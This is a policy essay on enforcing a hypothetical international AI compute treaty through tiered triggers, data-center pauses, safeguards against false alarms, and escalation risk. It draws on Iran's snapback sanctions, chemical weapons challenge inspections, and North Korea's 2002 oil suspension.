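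Goldschmidt wanted to prevent delays like the one in Iran's case. The IAEA's board found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005, but the Security Council did not make suspension mandatory until July 2006 and did not impose sanctions until that December. Under the proposed rule, the finding itself would have triggered the obligation to suspend. Governments would also have accepted the rule before they knew whether it would apply to a friend or an enemy. That uncertainty may be why the Council never adopted the resolution.

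Advocates of tiered triggers favor measures like Goldschmidt's, which can be reversed by withdrawing inspectors and restarting centrifuges. But he required a formal finding as evidence, and the board had taken years to reach one. An automatic response saves little time if it depends on a slow political decision, and states that oppose the response will also oppose the finding.

For AI, the trigger would have to come earlier, for instance when the verifier reports that a mismatch is still unexplained after a fixed number of days. Full automation by the chips themselves is further off. According to Ansari, international proposals depend on technical mechanisms, such as metering built into chips, that do not yet exist in a form reliable enough for governance. Automatic rules also can't allow for unforeseen circumstances, such as an earthquake that damages half the meters in a region, so they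 are best suited to measures that do little harm if imposed by mistake.

### Measures that stand unless blocked

A third option is to let a measure take effect unless enough states oppose it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection requested by one state goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected state takes part in that decision. Scher and colleagues modeled their inspections on this system but reversed the default, so that a single objection blocks an inspection.

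Despite the permissive default, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, even though some governments openly accused others of violations. A state that requests one risks a public failure if the inspectors find nothing.

In 2025, states used the best-known mechanism of this type, which diplomats called the snapback. When the Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 deal, the Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them. The negotiators therefore agreed that if a participant notified the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance", the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote.

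Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. The text required only that they believe Iran was in serious breach, but they had strong evidence. The deal allowed Iran 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to at most 3.67%, and the IAEA had reported a stock of more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60%. The three governments offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for this stock and resumed talks with the United States. They judged Iran's response insufficient. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won 4 of the 15 votes. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won 4 votes a week later, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

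The mechanism worked as intended, since Russia and China, both permanent members, opposed the sanctions but could not stop them. However, both called the move legally void and refused to recognize the restored sanctions. A default rule can decide the outcome of a vote without securing the losing side's cooperation. That cooperation matters more for AI because a pause normally requires the inspected state to switch off its own chips. A halt in chip shipments would be easier to impose over that state's objections.

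Snapback is also too slow to copy directly. The deal allowed up to 35 days of dispute talks before the 30-day countdown, for a total of up to 65 days, and the example data center needs only 58. Snapback is a poor model for ending a measure, too, because the Council would need a new resolution to lift the sanctions again, and a single permanent member could veto it. A reversible measure should be as easy to end as to begin, so a pause needs an expiry date.

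### The data center on a full ladder

The same agreement can use all of these triggers at different steps. Suppose the data center is subject to a limit of 10^26 FLOP, and a council consists of the United States, China and five states acceptable to both. The accuser and the inspected state do not vote on a case between them, which leaves five votes. Suppose also that a forbidden 58-day run begins on day 0 and immediately causes the surplus in the power readings. The probabilities come from the earlier examples.

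| Day | Evidence | Measure | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Power use more than 10% above prediction for seven days (25%) | Request for an explanation and an order to keep all logs | Nobody, because the step is automatic | Acknowledgment in 36 hours, explanation in 5 days |
| 12 | No adequate explanation | Focused investigation | Head of the verifier | Access in 24 hours, result in 10 days |
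| 22 | Further signs of a violation (82%), or refused access (77%) | Precautionary pause | Verifier, unless three of the five voting states block it within 3 days | Chips off in 24 hours, back on after 30 days |
| 23 | Pause in force and case still open | Code review by inspectors whom both sides trust | Head of the verifier | Result in 20 days |
| 43 | Conclusive evidence (97%) | Finding of noncompliance, then confiscation or sanctions | Four of the five voting states | Vote before the pause ends on day 53 |

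On day 7, a 25% suspicion would already justify a short pause if the alternative were to do nothing. But the run is only 12% complete, so the verifier has time to spend five days finding out whether the operator has a simple explanation. Writing the letter should not require a vote, because it places very little burden on an innocent operator.

Most false alarms should end during the investigation. If the inspectors trace the surplus to a faulty meter, the site loses no working time. If they search thoroughly and find nothing, the suspicion falls to 9% and the verifier closes the case. A state that keeps the inspectors out gains no time, because the refusal lets the verifier order the pause at once.

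If the investigation finds further signs of a violation, the chips are off by day 23, with the run about 40% complete. The voting states can still cancel the pause, but the verifier doesn't have to wait for them. If no violation occurred at the site and the pause lasts all 30 days, the owner loses about $29 million in rent, plus any business that doesn't return.

The ladder requires a pause before inspectors read the code, the reverse of Baker and colleagues' order, because only the pause can be undone. Some operators would consider the pause worse, particularly if their code is ordinary and their customers are unwilling to wait. The agreement could let an operator avoid the pause by opening its code on day 22.

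To settle the case, the code review must raise the suspicion from 82% to 97%, which requires evidence at least six or seven times more likely to appear if there was a violation than if there was not. A program for training a model above the limit would easily meet that test. The review could instead show that the surplus came from a permitted military project. If fewer than four states vote for a finding, the chips are turned back on.

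This timetable works only because the run takes 58 days. If five such data centers shared the work, they would finish in under 12 days, before the explanation was due. The indicator would then have to be shorter than seven days of surplus power, so brief fluctuations would cause more false alarms. Deadlines should therefore depend on the breakout time of all the computing that might be involved.

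Any timetable of this kind would be too slow under MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, because the site could exceed the limit long before the first letter went out. An agreement with so strict a limit has to keep unverified chips switched off from the start, as Article VII does, and let the inspected state earn permission to turn them on.

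## How low thresholds could be abused, and safeguards against it

A rival could raise an alarm that it does not believe to stop a competitor from running its chips. The timetable for the data center does not account for this. The less evidence an agreement requires for a pause, the less the accuser has to find or invent.

### What an accuser could gain

A 30-day pause costs the owner of the site about $29 million in rent and the accuser almost nothing. In a close race, the accuser also gains up to a month on its rival. It can do this without lying, by reporting every ambiguous reading at the rival's most important data centers and overlooking the same readings at its allies' sites. Selective reporting is harder to punish than fabrication because each report is accurate.

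An accuser might care more about the investigation than about the pause. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence services had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Inspectors at an AI company could learn something a competitor would value even more, such as a training method that saves months of work. MIRI's draft does little to prevent this. Its inspectors may pass on to the Executive Council only what is relevant to the agreement, but the same article requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, including inspection results, unfiltered. Any trade secret that reaches the technical body therefore also reaches the owner's main rival. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to insist on checking compliance for themselves.

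Inspectors can protect secrets by looking at less, but then they learn less. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports on a workshop where 28 experts talked through a fictional inspection of a chemical plant. The host let the inspectors enter only 5 of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. If a single room had held the evidence, they would have had a two-in-three chance of missing it. Software can also hide the details of a chemical analysis and report only whether a listed chemical weapon agent is present, but the chemist then cannot tell whether the instrument is working properly. Yes-or-no compliance tests for AI code would have the same drawback. An operator that reveals very little may therefore have trouble clearing itself, and its chips may stay off longer.

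A rival could also plant evidence, for instance by bribing an employee to report a secret training run or by tampering with a power meter. In the earlier example, a power mismatch and a whistleblower report raised the suspicion to 77%. Suppose a rival plants a false informant at one in ten of the mismatched sites where nobody else has come forward. Reports would then appear in 37% of violations instead of 30%, and in about 13% of innocent cases instead of 3%. The same two signals would justify a suspicion of only 49%, but a verifier that did not know about the planting would still put it at 77%.

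Checking for forgery takes time. In February 2003 the IAEA received documents that appeared to show Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger, and about a month later it announced that they were not authentic. A month is more than half the time the forbidden run would take at the example data center.

### Short pauses that become an embargo

On the ladder for the data center, 23 days pass between the first unusual reading and the shutdown. If a rival could produce a new alarm as soon as each 30-day pause ended, the site would repeatedly run for 23 days and then stand idle for 30. It would be off for about 207 days a year, which few customers would accept, even though no single pause exceeded its limit. The rival could also rotate its complaints among several sites so that no single site's record showed an obvious pattern.

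A temporary measure can also last for years because nobody can meet the condition for ending it. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council decided that it would lift its embargo on Iraqi exports only once Iraq had disarmed. According to *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*, the UN's inspectors could never guarantee that Iraq had fully complied. The main sanctions lasted until 2003. The following year, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile of chemical weapons in 1991. It had been reasonable to suspect Iraq, which had repeatedly deceived and obstructed the inspectors. But the embargo outlasted the stockpile by more than a decade because it could end only when Iraq had shown that it had no such weapons.

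The power-off rule in MIRI's draft sets no end date, so an innocent operator could remain shut down simply because the verifier's instruments had not improved. By contrast, the draft requires military strikes and other protective actions to stop once the threat is gone.

### Who can stop whose chips

These dangers vary by state. Shipment halts can be misused mainly against China, and even a strict evidentiary threshold might not prevent this. An American official can delay a delivery by leaving the license application unanswered, without ever calling the delay a response to a suspected violation. An agreement would therefore need deadlines for ordinary licensing decisions as well as rules for halts.

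Powering down data centers is more even-handed because it requires the cooperation of whichever state is inspected. The United States would probably face more alarms, since it has about six times as much computing as China by Rhodium Group's estimate. But each pause would hurt China more, because switching off 20,000 chips would idle almost 2% of China's estimated 1.12 million and only about 0.3% of an American stock six times as large. An accuser that could choose its target would choose a site its rival could not easily replace.

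States that rent their computing abroad are more exposed than either power. A cloud pause could cut off all their advanced computing at once, and they have no chips or cloud services to withhold in return. Under MIRI's draft, they would also have no vote on the Executive Council at first.

Negotiators could reduce the imbalance by making an observed power-down the usual first response to a suspicious data center, rather than a shipment halt. Where a halt is necessary, the manufacturer could keep making the buyer's chips and store them in a third country. The buyer would keep its place in the queue and could receive the chips within days if the investigation cleared it.

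### False alarms that the inspected state provokes

The inspected state can abuse a low threshold too, by setting off alarms until the verifier stops taking them seriously. The operator of the 20-megawatt data center can exceed its predicted electricity use by 10% just by running 2 megawatts of heaters. At $80 per megawatt-hour, a week of this costs about $27,000, probably less than the investigation that follows.

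Each harmless power mismatch makes the next one weaker evidence of a violation. In the earlier calculation, 5% of innocent site checks produced a mismatch. If a state raised that rate to 40% at its own sites, the probability of a violation given a mismatch there would be about 4% instead of 25%. The state could then begin a forbidden run, and the verifier would be unable to tell the resulting mismatch from the harmless ones.

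Armies have exploited this effect, or at least benefited from it. In May 1973, Israel mobilized reserves in response to Egyptian military preparations, but no attack came. Egypt then held more exercises near the Suez Canal, and in October Israel hesitated, mobilizing only hours before Egypt and Syria attacked.

An AI agreement could make provocation less rewarding by requiring operators to fix whatever causes repeated surpluses. If the cause remained after three alarms, the verifier could station inspectors at the site permanently. Raising the alarm threshold for that site alone would be a mistake, because a state that wanted to cheat would be trying to achieve that.

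A state or its allies can also misuse the inspection process. During the Syrian civil war, Russia and Iran, which supported the Syrian government, proposed their own plan to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW's Executive Council voted the plan down. Western diplomats told The Century Foundation, an American think tank, that they were unsure of the plan's exact purpose but suspected it was meant to derail existing investigations or, if rejected, to discredit later ones.

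### The challenge inspections that nobody requested

Since 1997, Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention has let any member request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The accuser must supply the information behind its concern and refrain from unfounded requests. As a safeguard, the Executive Council can stop an inspection within 12 hours by a three-quarters vote (31 of its 41 members), but only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The council's discussions may not delay the inspectors.

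The council also reviews the case afterward. If it finds that the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, it considers whether that state should pay some of the costs. The article specifies no other penalty for abuse. MIRI's draft leaves out the rule against unfounded requests.

Governments had still not used these provisions by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW's staff have no power to start an investigation themselves if governments do not, as the OPCW (2025) reminded its members that October.

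Tucker says the likely reasons for caution were politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. In 2002 the United States was accusing Iran of violating the convention and Cuba was accusing the United States, yet neither dispute led to a request for a challenge inspection. That January, John Bolton, a senior American arms control official, complained that some members treated such inspections as little better than an abuse of political power. The stigma of abuse may also have discouraged honest requests.

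Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes how members settled most early concerns through bilateral talks and other cooperative procedures. When chemical attacks were reported in Syria, members created special missions instead of using the convention's own procedures, which they considered too politically sensitive. The missions were flexible but had no agreed standard of proof, which made their conclusions easier to dispute. Syria and Russia challenged the report on the 2018 attack at Douma on many points, including the choice of laboratories and witnesses.

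Another explanation, offered in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), is that governments do not request challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. This fits Syria, which had Russia's support, but it does not explain why Cuba made no request against the United States, or why no government made one in less prominent cases.

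Safeguards against abusive inspection requests do not restrain a government that acts without requesting an inspection. A week after the Douma attack, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the targets, a research center at Barzah, twice in 2017 and found no sign of a violation. Their findings were not conclusive, since Syria had delayed the first visit and had more than five weeks' notice of it.

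The 12-hour rule probably explains little of this record. An accuser only had to avoid 31 opposing votes, which would have been easy for the United States. For the same reason, the rule might not have stopped a dishonest accuser with a dozen allies on the council.

Challenge inspections have not been abused, but this is only weak reassurance for AI, because an accuser gains so little from them. An inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it, and the accuser is embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. An AI pause would slow a rival even if no violation were found.

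### Complaints about cheap imports

In trade law, provisional anti-dumping duties benefit the accuser in this way. Dumping means selling goods abroad below their normal value, usually the price in the exporter's home market. When a domestic industry complains, the government investigates whether the imports are dumped and whether they injure that industry. World Trade Organization rules allow the government to impose a provisional duty before the investigation ends if a preliminary finding supports the complaint and the duty is needed to prevent further injury. The government must wait at least 60 days after opening the case, and the duty normally lasts no more than four months, or up to nine in some cases. If the final finding clears the exporter, the government refunds the duty.

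In the United States, a complaint passes the first injury test if there is a "reasonable indication" of injury, a lower standard than the final one. The economists Robert Staiger and Frank Wolak studied American cases from the early 1980s and estimated in 1994 that imports fell during an investigation by about half as much as they would have under a final duty. They also inferred that some industries filed complaints to get this effect, whether or not they expected to win. Thomas Prusa had argued in 1992 that companies used complaints to bargain with foreign competitors, which would explain why they withdrew so many after reaching a settlement.

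This evidence is indirect because economists have to infer a company's motives from patterns in filings and imports. An honest complaint can also reduce trade, since importers fear the duty that may follow. Still, the evidence suggests that a low preliminary threshold attracts some strategic complaints when the complainant benefits from the investigation. Rival AI powers would have at least as strong a motive to file such complaints as steel companies do.

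The refund also covers only the duty, not the orders that the exporter lost while buyers were nervous. The 60-day wait protects exporters from hasty decisions, but a training run that takes 58 days would finish before a wait that long ended. Negotiators need safeguards that work after the chips are turned off, or that take very little time beforehand.

### Expiry dates and stronger evidence for renewal

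Automatic expiry is the least burdensome safeguard because it does not delay the first response. It prevents a measure from continuing only because nobody can agree to lift it. However, a guilty state may get its chips back too soon. In the example, the forbidden run has 35 days left when the pause begins on day 23. If the pause expires and the operator still has its checkpoint, the verifier has those 35 days to find better evidence before the run is complete.

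An expiry date alone would not prevent a series of short pauses. The agreement should also limit the total time a site can spend switched off without a finding of noncompliance, for example to 60 days in any year. After that, the verifier would have to let the site operate and post inspectors there instead. A cheat could deliberately set off alarms to use up the 60 days, so days lost through obstruction should not count toward the limit.

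Renewing a pause should require more evidence than starting one, because a longer pause does more harm. On the earlier figures, a 25% suspicion justifies at most 90 days. Suppose an agreement required a suspicion of 25% for the first 30 days, 50% for the next 30 and 75% for a third month. For each renewal, the verifier would need new evidence that was three times as likely to appear if there was a violation as if there was not. A rival that had planted one informant would have to fabricate something else every month, and each fabrication would give investigators another chance to discover the deception.

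This rule could encourage an accuser with several pieces of evidence to reveal one and save the rest for renewals. The agreement could remove that incentive by refusing to count evidence the accuser already held when the pause began. Intelligence agencies would dislike this, because they sometimes need weeks to decide whether they can reveal a report without exposing its source. An independent reviewer could receive such reports in confidence at the start and disclose them later.

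### Who pays after a false alarm

Compensation makes a mistaken pause less harmful to its victim, and it doesn't have to slow the response, because the payment comes afterward. But if every one of the 39 false alarms in the earlier example led to a 30-day pause at a site of this size, compensation would cost about $1.1 billion a year. That expense would give the members a reason to pay for better meters.

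The accuser should not have to pay for every honest mistake. If it thought a violation was 25% likely, it would have a 75% chance of owing $29 million, so a small country might not report a real violation. But a great power might consider that amount a bargain for slowing its main competitor by a month. A fund to which all members contribute would be a fairer way to compensate operators for honest mistakes, but it should cover only losses that the operator can document. If half the chips were already idle, a payment based on the normal rent for the whole site would give the operator twice what it had lost, so operators could profit from provoking false alarms.

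Penalties are better suited to accusers who act in bad faith, but bad faith is hard to prove. Suppose a false accusation is worth $50 million to the accuser, and investigators can prove one such case in ten. The penalty would have to exceed $500 million to make false accusations unprofitable on average. A government facing a fine of that size might hesitate to report a genuine suspicion, in case investigators misjudged its motives. The fine should therefore require conclusive evidence of deliberate fabrication. For careless accusations, a state could lose its right to request pauses for a year, while the verifier continued to respond to its own instruments. Neither penalty would delay the first response to a report, though fear of being penalized could make states slower to report in the first place.

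### Annual caps and independent reviewers

An annual cap limits harassment without slowing any response until the cap is reached, but after that there can be no response for the rest of the year. The limit of 20 challenge inspections per country each year in MIRI's draft may be plenty for hidden sites, but a similar cap on investigations of declared data centers could run out quickly. If all 200 sites in the earlier example were in one country, untampered meters would produce about 52 alarms a year, some real and some false. Inspectors responding to them would use up 20 visits by late May, and a violator could then start a forbidden run in June.

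It would be better to cap how many inspections each accuser can request than how many a country can face. An accuser would get a request back whenever inspectors confirmed its suspicion, much as tennis players keep a challenge to a line call when they are right, so accusers would save their requests for cases they believed in. Alarms from the verifier's own instruments should not count toward any cap.

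Technical review by people who do not work for the accuser is the best protection against planted evidence and selective reporting. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, argue that findings from a neutral body are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. They also propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This would help with the reluctance to accuse that left challenge inspections unused, but anyone able to tamper with the instruments could still trigger a response.

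Review takes longer than the other safeguards. The ladder gives investigators ten days, about a sixth of the 58-day run. If five sites shared the work, the run would be almost finished by the time the review ended. The verifier could instead order a three-day emergency pause, which would end automatically unless the reviewers judged the evidence authentic and strong enough. A mistaken pause would cost the example site about $2.9 million. Three days would be enough to test a meter and question an informant, but not always enough to detect a good forgery.

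Independent reviewers may be hard to find. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The OPCW also limits most inspectors to seven years of service. An AI verifier with similar rules would employ people who expected to work next for a company they were inspecting or for its rival. To avoid this, it would have to pay them much more, offer them longer careers and restrict where they could work afterward.

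## How reversible measures could escalate a crisis

Even an honest accuser that follows every rule can start a crisis, because the inspected state responds to what it believes the accuser is doing and may assume the worst. A pause that the verifier could lift within a month might therefore lead to irreversible losses.

### Four routes from a pause to a crisis

The inspected state might mistake the measure for the start of an attack. It would have to believe that the accuser is willing to attack and that the measure would make an attack easier. If the 20,000 chips in the example also help to detect intruders in government networks, switching them off would be a sensible first move in a cyberattack. Panda and McKeon note that the greater a technology's possible consequences, the harder governments find it to dismiss worst cases. Remote disablement would probably cause the most alarm, because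 it could stop chips across the whole country without anyone there agreeing to it. A shipment halt would cause less, since the state would keep everything its forces already use.

*Retaliation in kind* can occur even if the inspected state does not fear an attack. That state only has to believe that the accusation is a pretext, or that it can do enough harm to make the accuser back down. China, for example, could answer a halt in chip shipments by withholding rare earths. A state that thought the suspicion was sincere and expected the pause to be short would gain little by retaliating.

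A state that expects to lose access soon may rush to finish its work or hide it. Suppose the operator of the forbidden 58-day run receives the verifier's letter on day 7 and expects a pause on day 23. To do the remaining 51 days of work in those 16 days, it would need about 64,000 chips instead of 20,000. It might borrow them from other sites, or copy its checkpoint to a place the verifier doesn't know about. Either step makes sense only if the state believes it can keep whatever it finishes. An innocent operator might also hurry to move trade secrets out of the building before inspectors arrive, which would look like guilt.

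Finally, the inspected state may *leave the agreement*. For most states, the main benefit of an AI agreement would be their rivals' restraint. A government that thinks its rival has already stopped honoring the agreement has little reason to stay, and it may prefer to leave before its rival does.

The earlier thresholds did not include the cost of a crisis. Suppose again that a 30-day pause costs an innocent state 2 units and prevents 18 units of harm if the state is cheating. Suppose also that a crisis would cost 200 units and that the pause causes one with probability q, whether or not the state is guilty. The verifier should then order the pause only if:

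18p − 2(1 − p) > 200q

| Chance that the pause causes a crisis | Suspicion needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 9% | 100% |

At 9%, even certainty would not make the pause worthwhile. These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real value of q. The calculation also sets the risk of a crisis from doing nothing at zero, which may be wrong. But it shows that a small risk of escalation can matter more than the direct cost of the pause.

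### The oil suspension of 2002

North Korea is the closest historical test because the United States and its allies responded to intelligence about a suspected violation by suspending oil deliveries, which they could easily have resumed.

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze a small reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium at Yongbyon, and stopped building two larger reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze. In return, a US-led consortium called KEDO was to build two power reactors less suited to making weapons material, and the United States was to provide 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready. According to Pollack (2003), in *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework*, without the freeze the two larger reactors could have produced about 275 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for more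 than 40 bombs.

The agreement left a gap by not requiring North Korea to admit inspectors to undeclared sites until KEDO had completed a significant portion of the first new reactor. North Korea had, however, promised to work toward implementing a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas renounced uranium enrichment, the other way to make bomb material.

In the summer of 2002, US intelligence learned that North Korea had sharply increased its purchases of centrifuge parts. By September, analysts had concluded that the country had begun a production program, according to the Arms Control Association's *Doubts Rise on North Korea's Uranium-Enrichment Program* (2007). The CIA thought the enrichment plant was at least three years from operating.

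James Kelly, a senior State Department official, took the accusation to Pyongyang in early October. He presented no specific evidence and said that North Korea had to dismantle the program before relations could improve. Pollack found no sign that Washington had first asked North Korea for an explanation or raised the matter with the IAEA. The Americans reported that a senior North Korean official had admitted to the program, but North Korea said it had only asserted a right to nuclear weapons. On 25 October, North Korea offered to address American concerns in return for a non-aggression treaty, but Washington refused to negotiate.

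While the allies debated what to do, a tanker was carrying 47,000 tons of oil toward North Korea, a little over a month's supply. The Los Angeles Times' *Allies Agree With U.S., Suspend Oil for N. Korea* (2002) reports that the allies let the tanker deliver its cargo. On 14 November, KEDO (2002) announced that it would suspend deliveries from December and resume them only after North Korea took "concrete and credible actions" to dismantle the enrichment program completely.

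The agreement fell apart within eight weeks:

- *21 November.* North Korea accused the United States of breaking the only one of the Framework's four articles that anyone had observed, and linked the decision to American plans for a preemptive attack. The Acronym Institute's *Time to Decide Who Is to Blame for the Collapse* (2002) reproduces the statement.
- *22 November.* A South Korean official said that the North had barred KEDO from checking how it used the oil, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 22 November, 2002* (2002).
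- *29 November.* The IAEA's board asked North Korea to clarify the reports of enrichment. The reply, dated 2 December, rejected the resolution and did not answer the question, as the IAEA (2002) noted.
- *12 December.* North Korea announced that it would restart its frozen facilities, citing the loss of electricity. Whether it froze them again, it said, depended entirely on the attitude of the United States. The text is in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Statement on Nuclear Facilities & Selected Reaction, December 12-13*.
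- *22–31 December.* North Korea cut the seals and disrupted the surveillance equipment. On 27 December it ordered the inspectors out, and they left four days later, according to Kerr, in *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*.
- *10 January 2003.* North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. No country had done so before.

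Even then, North Korea said that it might reverse its withdrawal if oil deliveries resumed, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNET Week in Review 10 January, 2003* (2003). In its withdrawal statement, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003), it also offered to let the United States verify separately that it was making no weapons if American hostility ended. But the White House had said two days earlier that oil would not be part of any discussions. The United States could still have reversed its suspension of oil deliveries, but it did not want to do so under pressure.

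American visitors saw extracted plutonium at Yongbyon in 2004, and North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006.

### How good the intelligence was

In 2002, US intelligence agencies were highly confident that North Korea was trying to acquire the means to enrich uranium. In 2007, they were still highly confident that the effort had existed, but had only "at least moderate confidence" that it was continuing. Joseph DeTrani, the intelligence official responsible for North Korea, made the same distinction when a senator asked why enrichment had been serious enough to end the old agreement but did not prevent a new one, according to a transcript in freekorea.us' *Joe DiTrani on the Not-Quite-Agreed Framework and N. Korea's Uranium Program*.

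The suspicion had a real basis. In 2010, North Korea showed an enrichment plant with about 2,000 centrifuges to a group of visitors that included Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The plant does not prove that the CIA was right in 2002 about a large facility already under construction, since North Korea had eight years to build one after that. The evidence of the purchases was good, but the evidence of how far the program had progressed was much weaker. An AI verifier could easily be in the same position, sure that a state had bought undeclared chips but unsure whether it had switched them on.

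### How far the suspension caused the collapse

Pollack calls the collapse "virtually foreordained" once both governments had taken positions they would not negotiate. North Korea was angry that the new reactors were years behind schedule. The target date was 2003, but KEDO did not pour concrete for the first one until August 2002. That month, North Korea warned that the delay could end the agreement. Washington was unhappy that North Korea had not accounted for its earlier nuclear work. Pollack also takes the speed of the restart as a sign of careful planning, which suggests that North Korea had at least prepared for a break.

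North Korea had kept the plutonium freeze for eight years, even after President Bush called it part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002. It ended the freeze less than two weeks into the first month without oil shipments. Pollack thinks North Korea might eventually have restarted the reactor anyway, but that the cutoff made this much easier to justify.

The suspension therefore probably affected when and how the agreement ended more than whether it ended. Its effect is also hard to separate from the effects of the public accusation and the refusal to negotiate. The same suspension might have had a different result if combined with talks.

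Leaving the agreement is the route that fits this case best, though North Korea also retaliated on a small scale by barring the oil monitors. Its statements repeatedly mention an American attack, but they are weak evidence of what its leaders believed, because a government breaking a commitment has an incentive to say it feels threatened. Pollack suspects the leaders felt slighted as much as threatened.

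The clearest American mistake was to risk a restriction that was working. Hecker and Carlin (2019), in *We Are Teetering on the Edge of a Hinge Point*, argue that by concentrating on uranium enrichment, which would take a decade to become a real threat, Washington released a plutonium program that needed only a few years to produce a bomb. They write that North Korea had no nuclear weapons in October 2002, although the CIA thought it had probably produced enough plutonium for one or two. According to Sigal and von Hippel's *Book Review* (2023) of Hecker's memoir, Hecker blames the administration for never comparing the risks and benefits of walking away. The enrichment plant could not operate for another three years, so Washington had time to ask for an explanation and an inspection first.

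A verifier of AI development could repeat this mistake. If it pauses one data center over a power mismatch and the state responds by expelling all the inspectors, the verifier can no longer inspect any other site in the country. It should therefore weigh its estimate of B, the benefit of acting against a violator, against the value of the monitoring that the pause puts at risk.

### The export-control dispute of autumn 2025

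A faster exchange of restrictions between the United States and China in 2025 ended much better. On 30 September, Washington published the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions on listed foreign companies to their affiliates. In October, China greatly expanded its April rare-earth controls and added controls on some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. He and President Xi then met in South Korea, and in November, about six weeks after the American rule was published, both governments suspended their new restrictions for a year.

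Neither side was enforcing an agreement, so this dispute is evidence only about escalation through retaliation. Each government could quickly do serious damage to the other, but could also end its own measures by issuing a short notice, and their leaders were willing to meet. North Korea had much less to withhold. Its main option was to end the freeze, and when it did, it produced plutonium that a later notice could not remove.

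The truce was due to end on 10 November 2026. In September, Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned that if it lapsed, China's controls would return automatically, possibly affecting products from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets. According to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026), the two governments held a video call on 6 November. They announced extensions three days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the Affiliates Rule suspended until 10 January 2027. China extended the suspension of its rare-earth controls and of measures against 27 American companies to the same date.

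China extended its trade truce with the United States by two months without settling the dispute. It kept a 24% tariff on American goods suspended but left a 10% tariff in force. It also said it might adjust its countermeasures if Washington replaced the tariffs that courts had struck down, according to The Express Tribune's *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026).

The US government issued its new controls on advanced chips and rented computing on 16 November, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026) reports that on 24 November China still extended another suspension of export controls until 27 January. This suspension covered some exports to the United States with both civilian and military uses. China may have decided on the extension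 before the US rule appeared, so it is only modest evidence of restraint. A measure can also have lasting effects after it is formally suspended, as the H20 restriction did.

### The alternative of sabotage or force

Supporters of reversible measures can reply that even if a pause is risky, the alternatives are worse. A government that cannot order a pause may have to choose between letting a dangerous project continue and attacking it.

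In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run to missile strikes on data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

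If they are right, doing nothing also risks escalation, and only the difference between the two risks should count against the pause. Suppose a pause has a 5% chance of causing the 200-unit crisis, but without it there is a 4% chance that the accuser will sabotage the site and cause the same crisis. The pause then adds only 1 percentage point of risk, and the suspicion needed to justify it falls from 60% to 20%.

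North Korea's history supports this reply for 1994 but not for 2002. In the spring of 1994, the Clinton administration reportedly planned an air attack on Yongbyon in detail, although senior officials assumed it would start a full-scale war. Former president Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang led to the freeze instead, so a reversible arrangement probably did replace a possible strike. But in 2002, according to Pollack, American planners saw no realistic military option for eliminating the program, so the oil suspension replaced patience or negotiation rather than force. Advocates of a pause therefore have to show that someone would use force without it, and explain why a letter or an inspection would not be enough.

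The case for ordering a pause despite its risks may become stronger over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better monitoring and security could make covert sabotage infeasible. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. If the only alternative to a pause is a missile attack, a pause may be worth ordering even if it is fairly risky.

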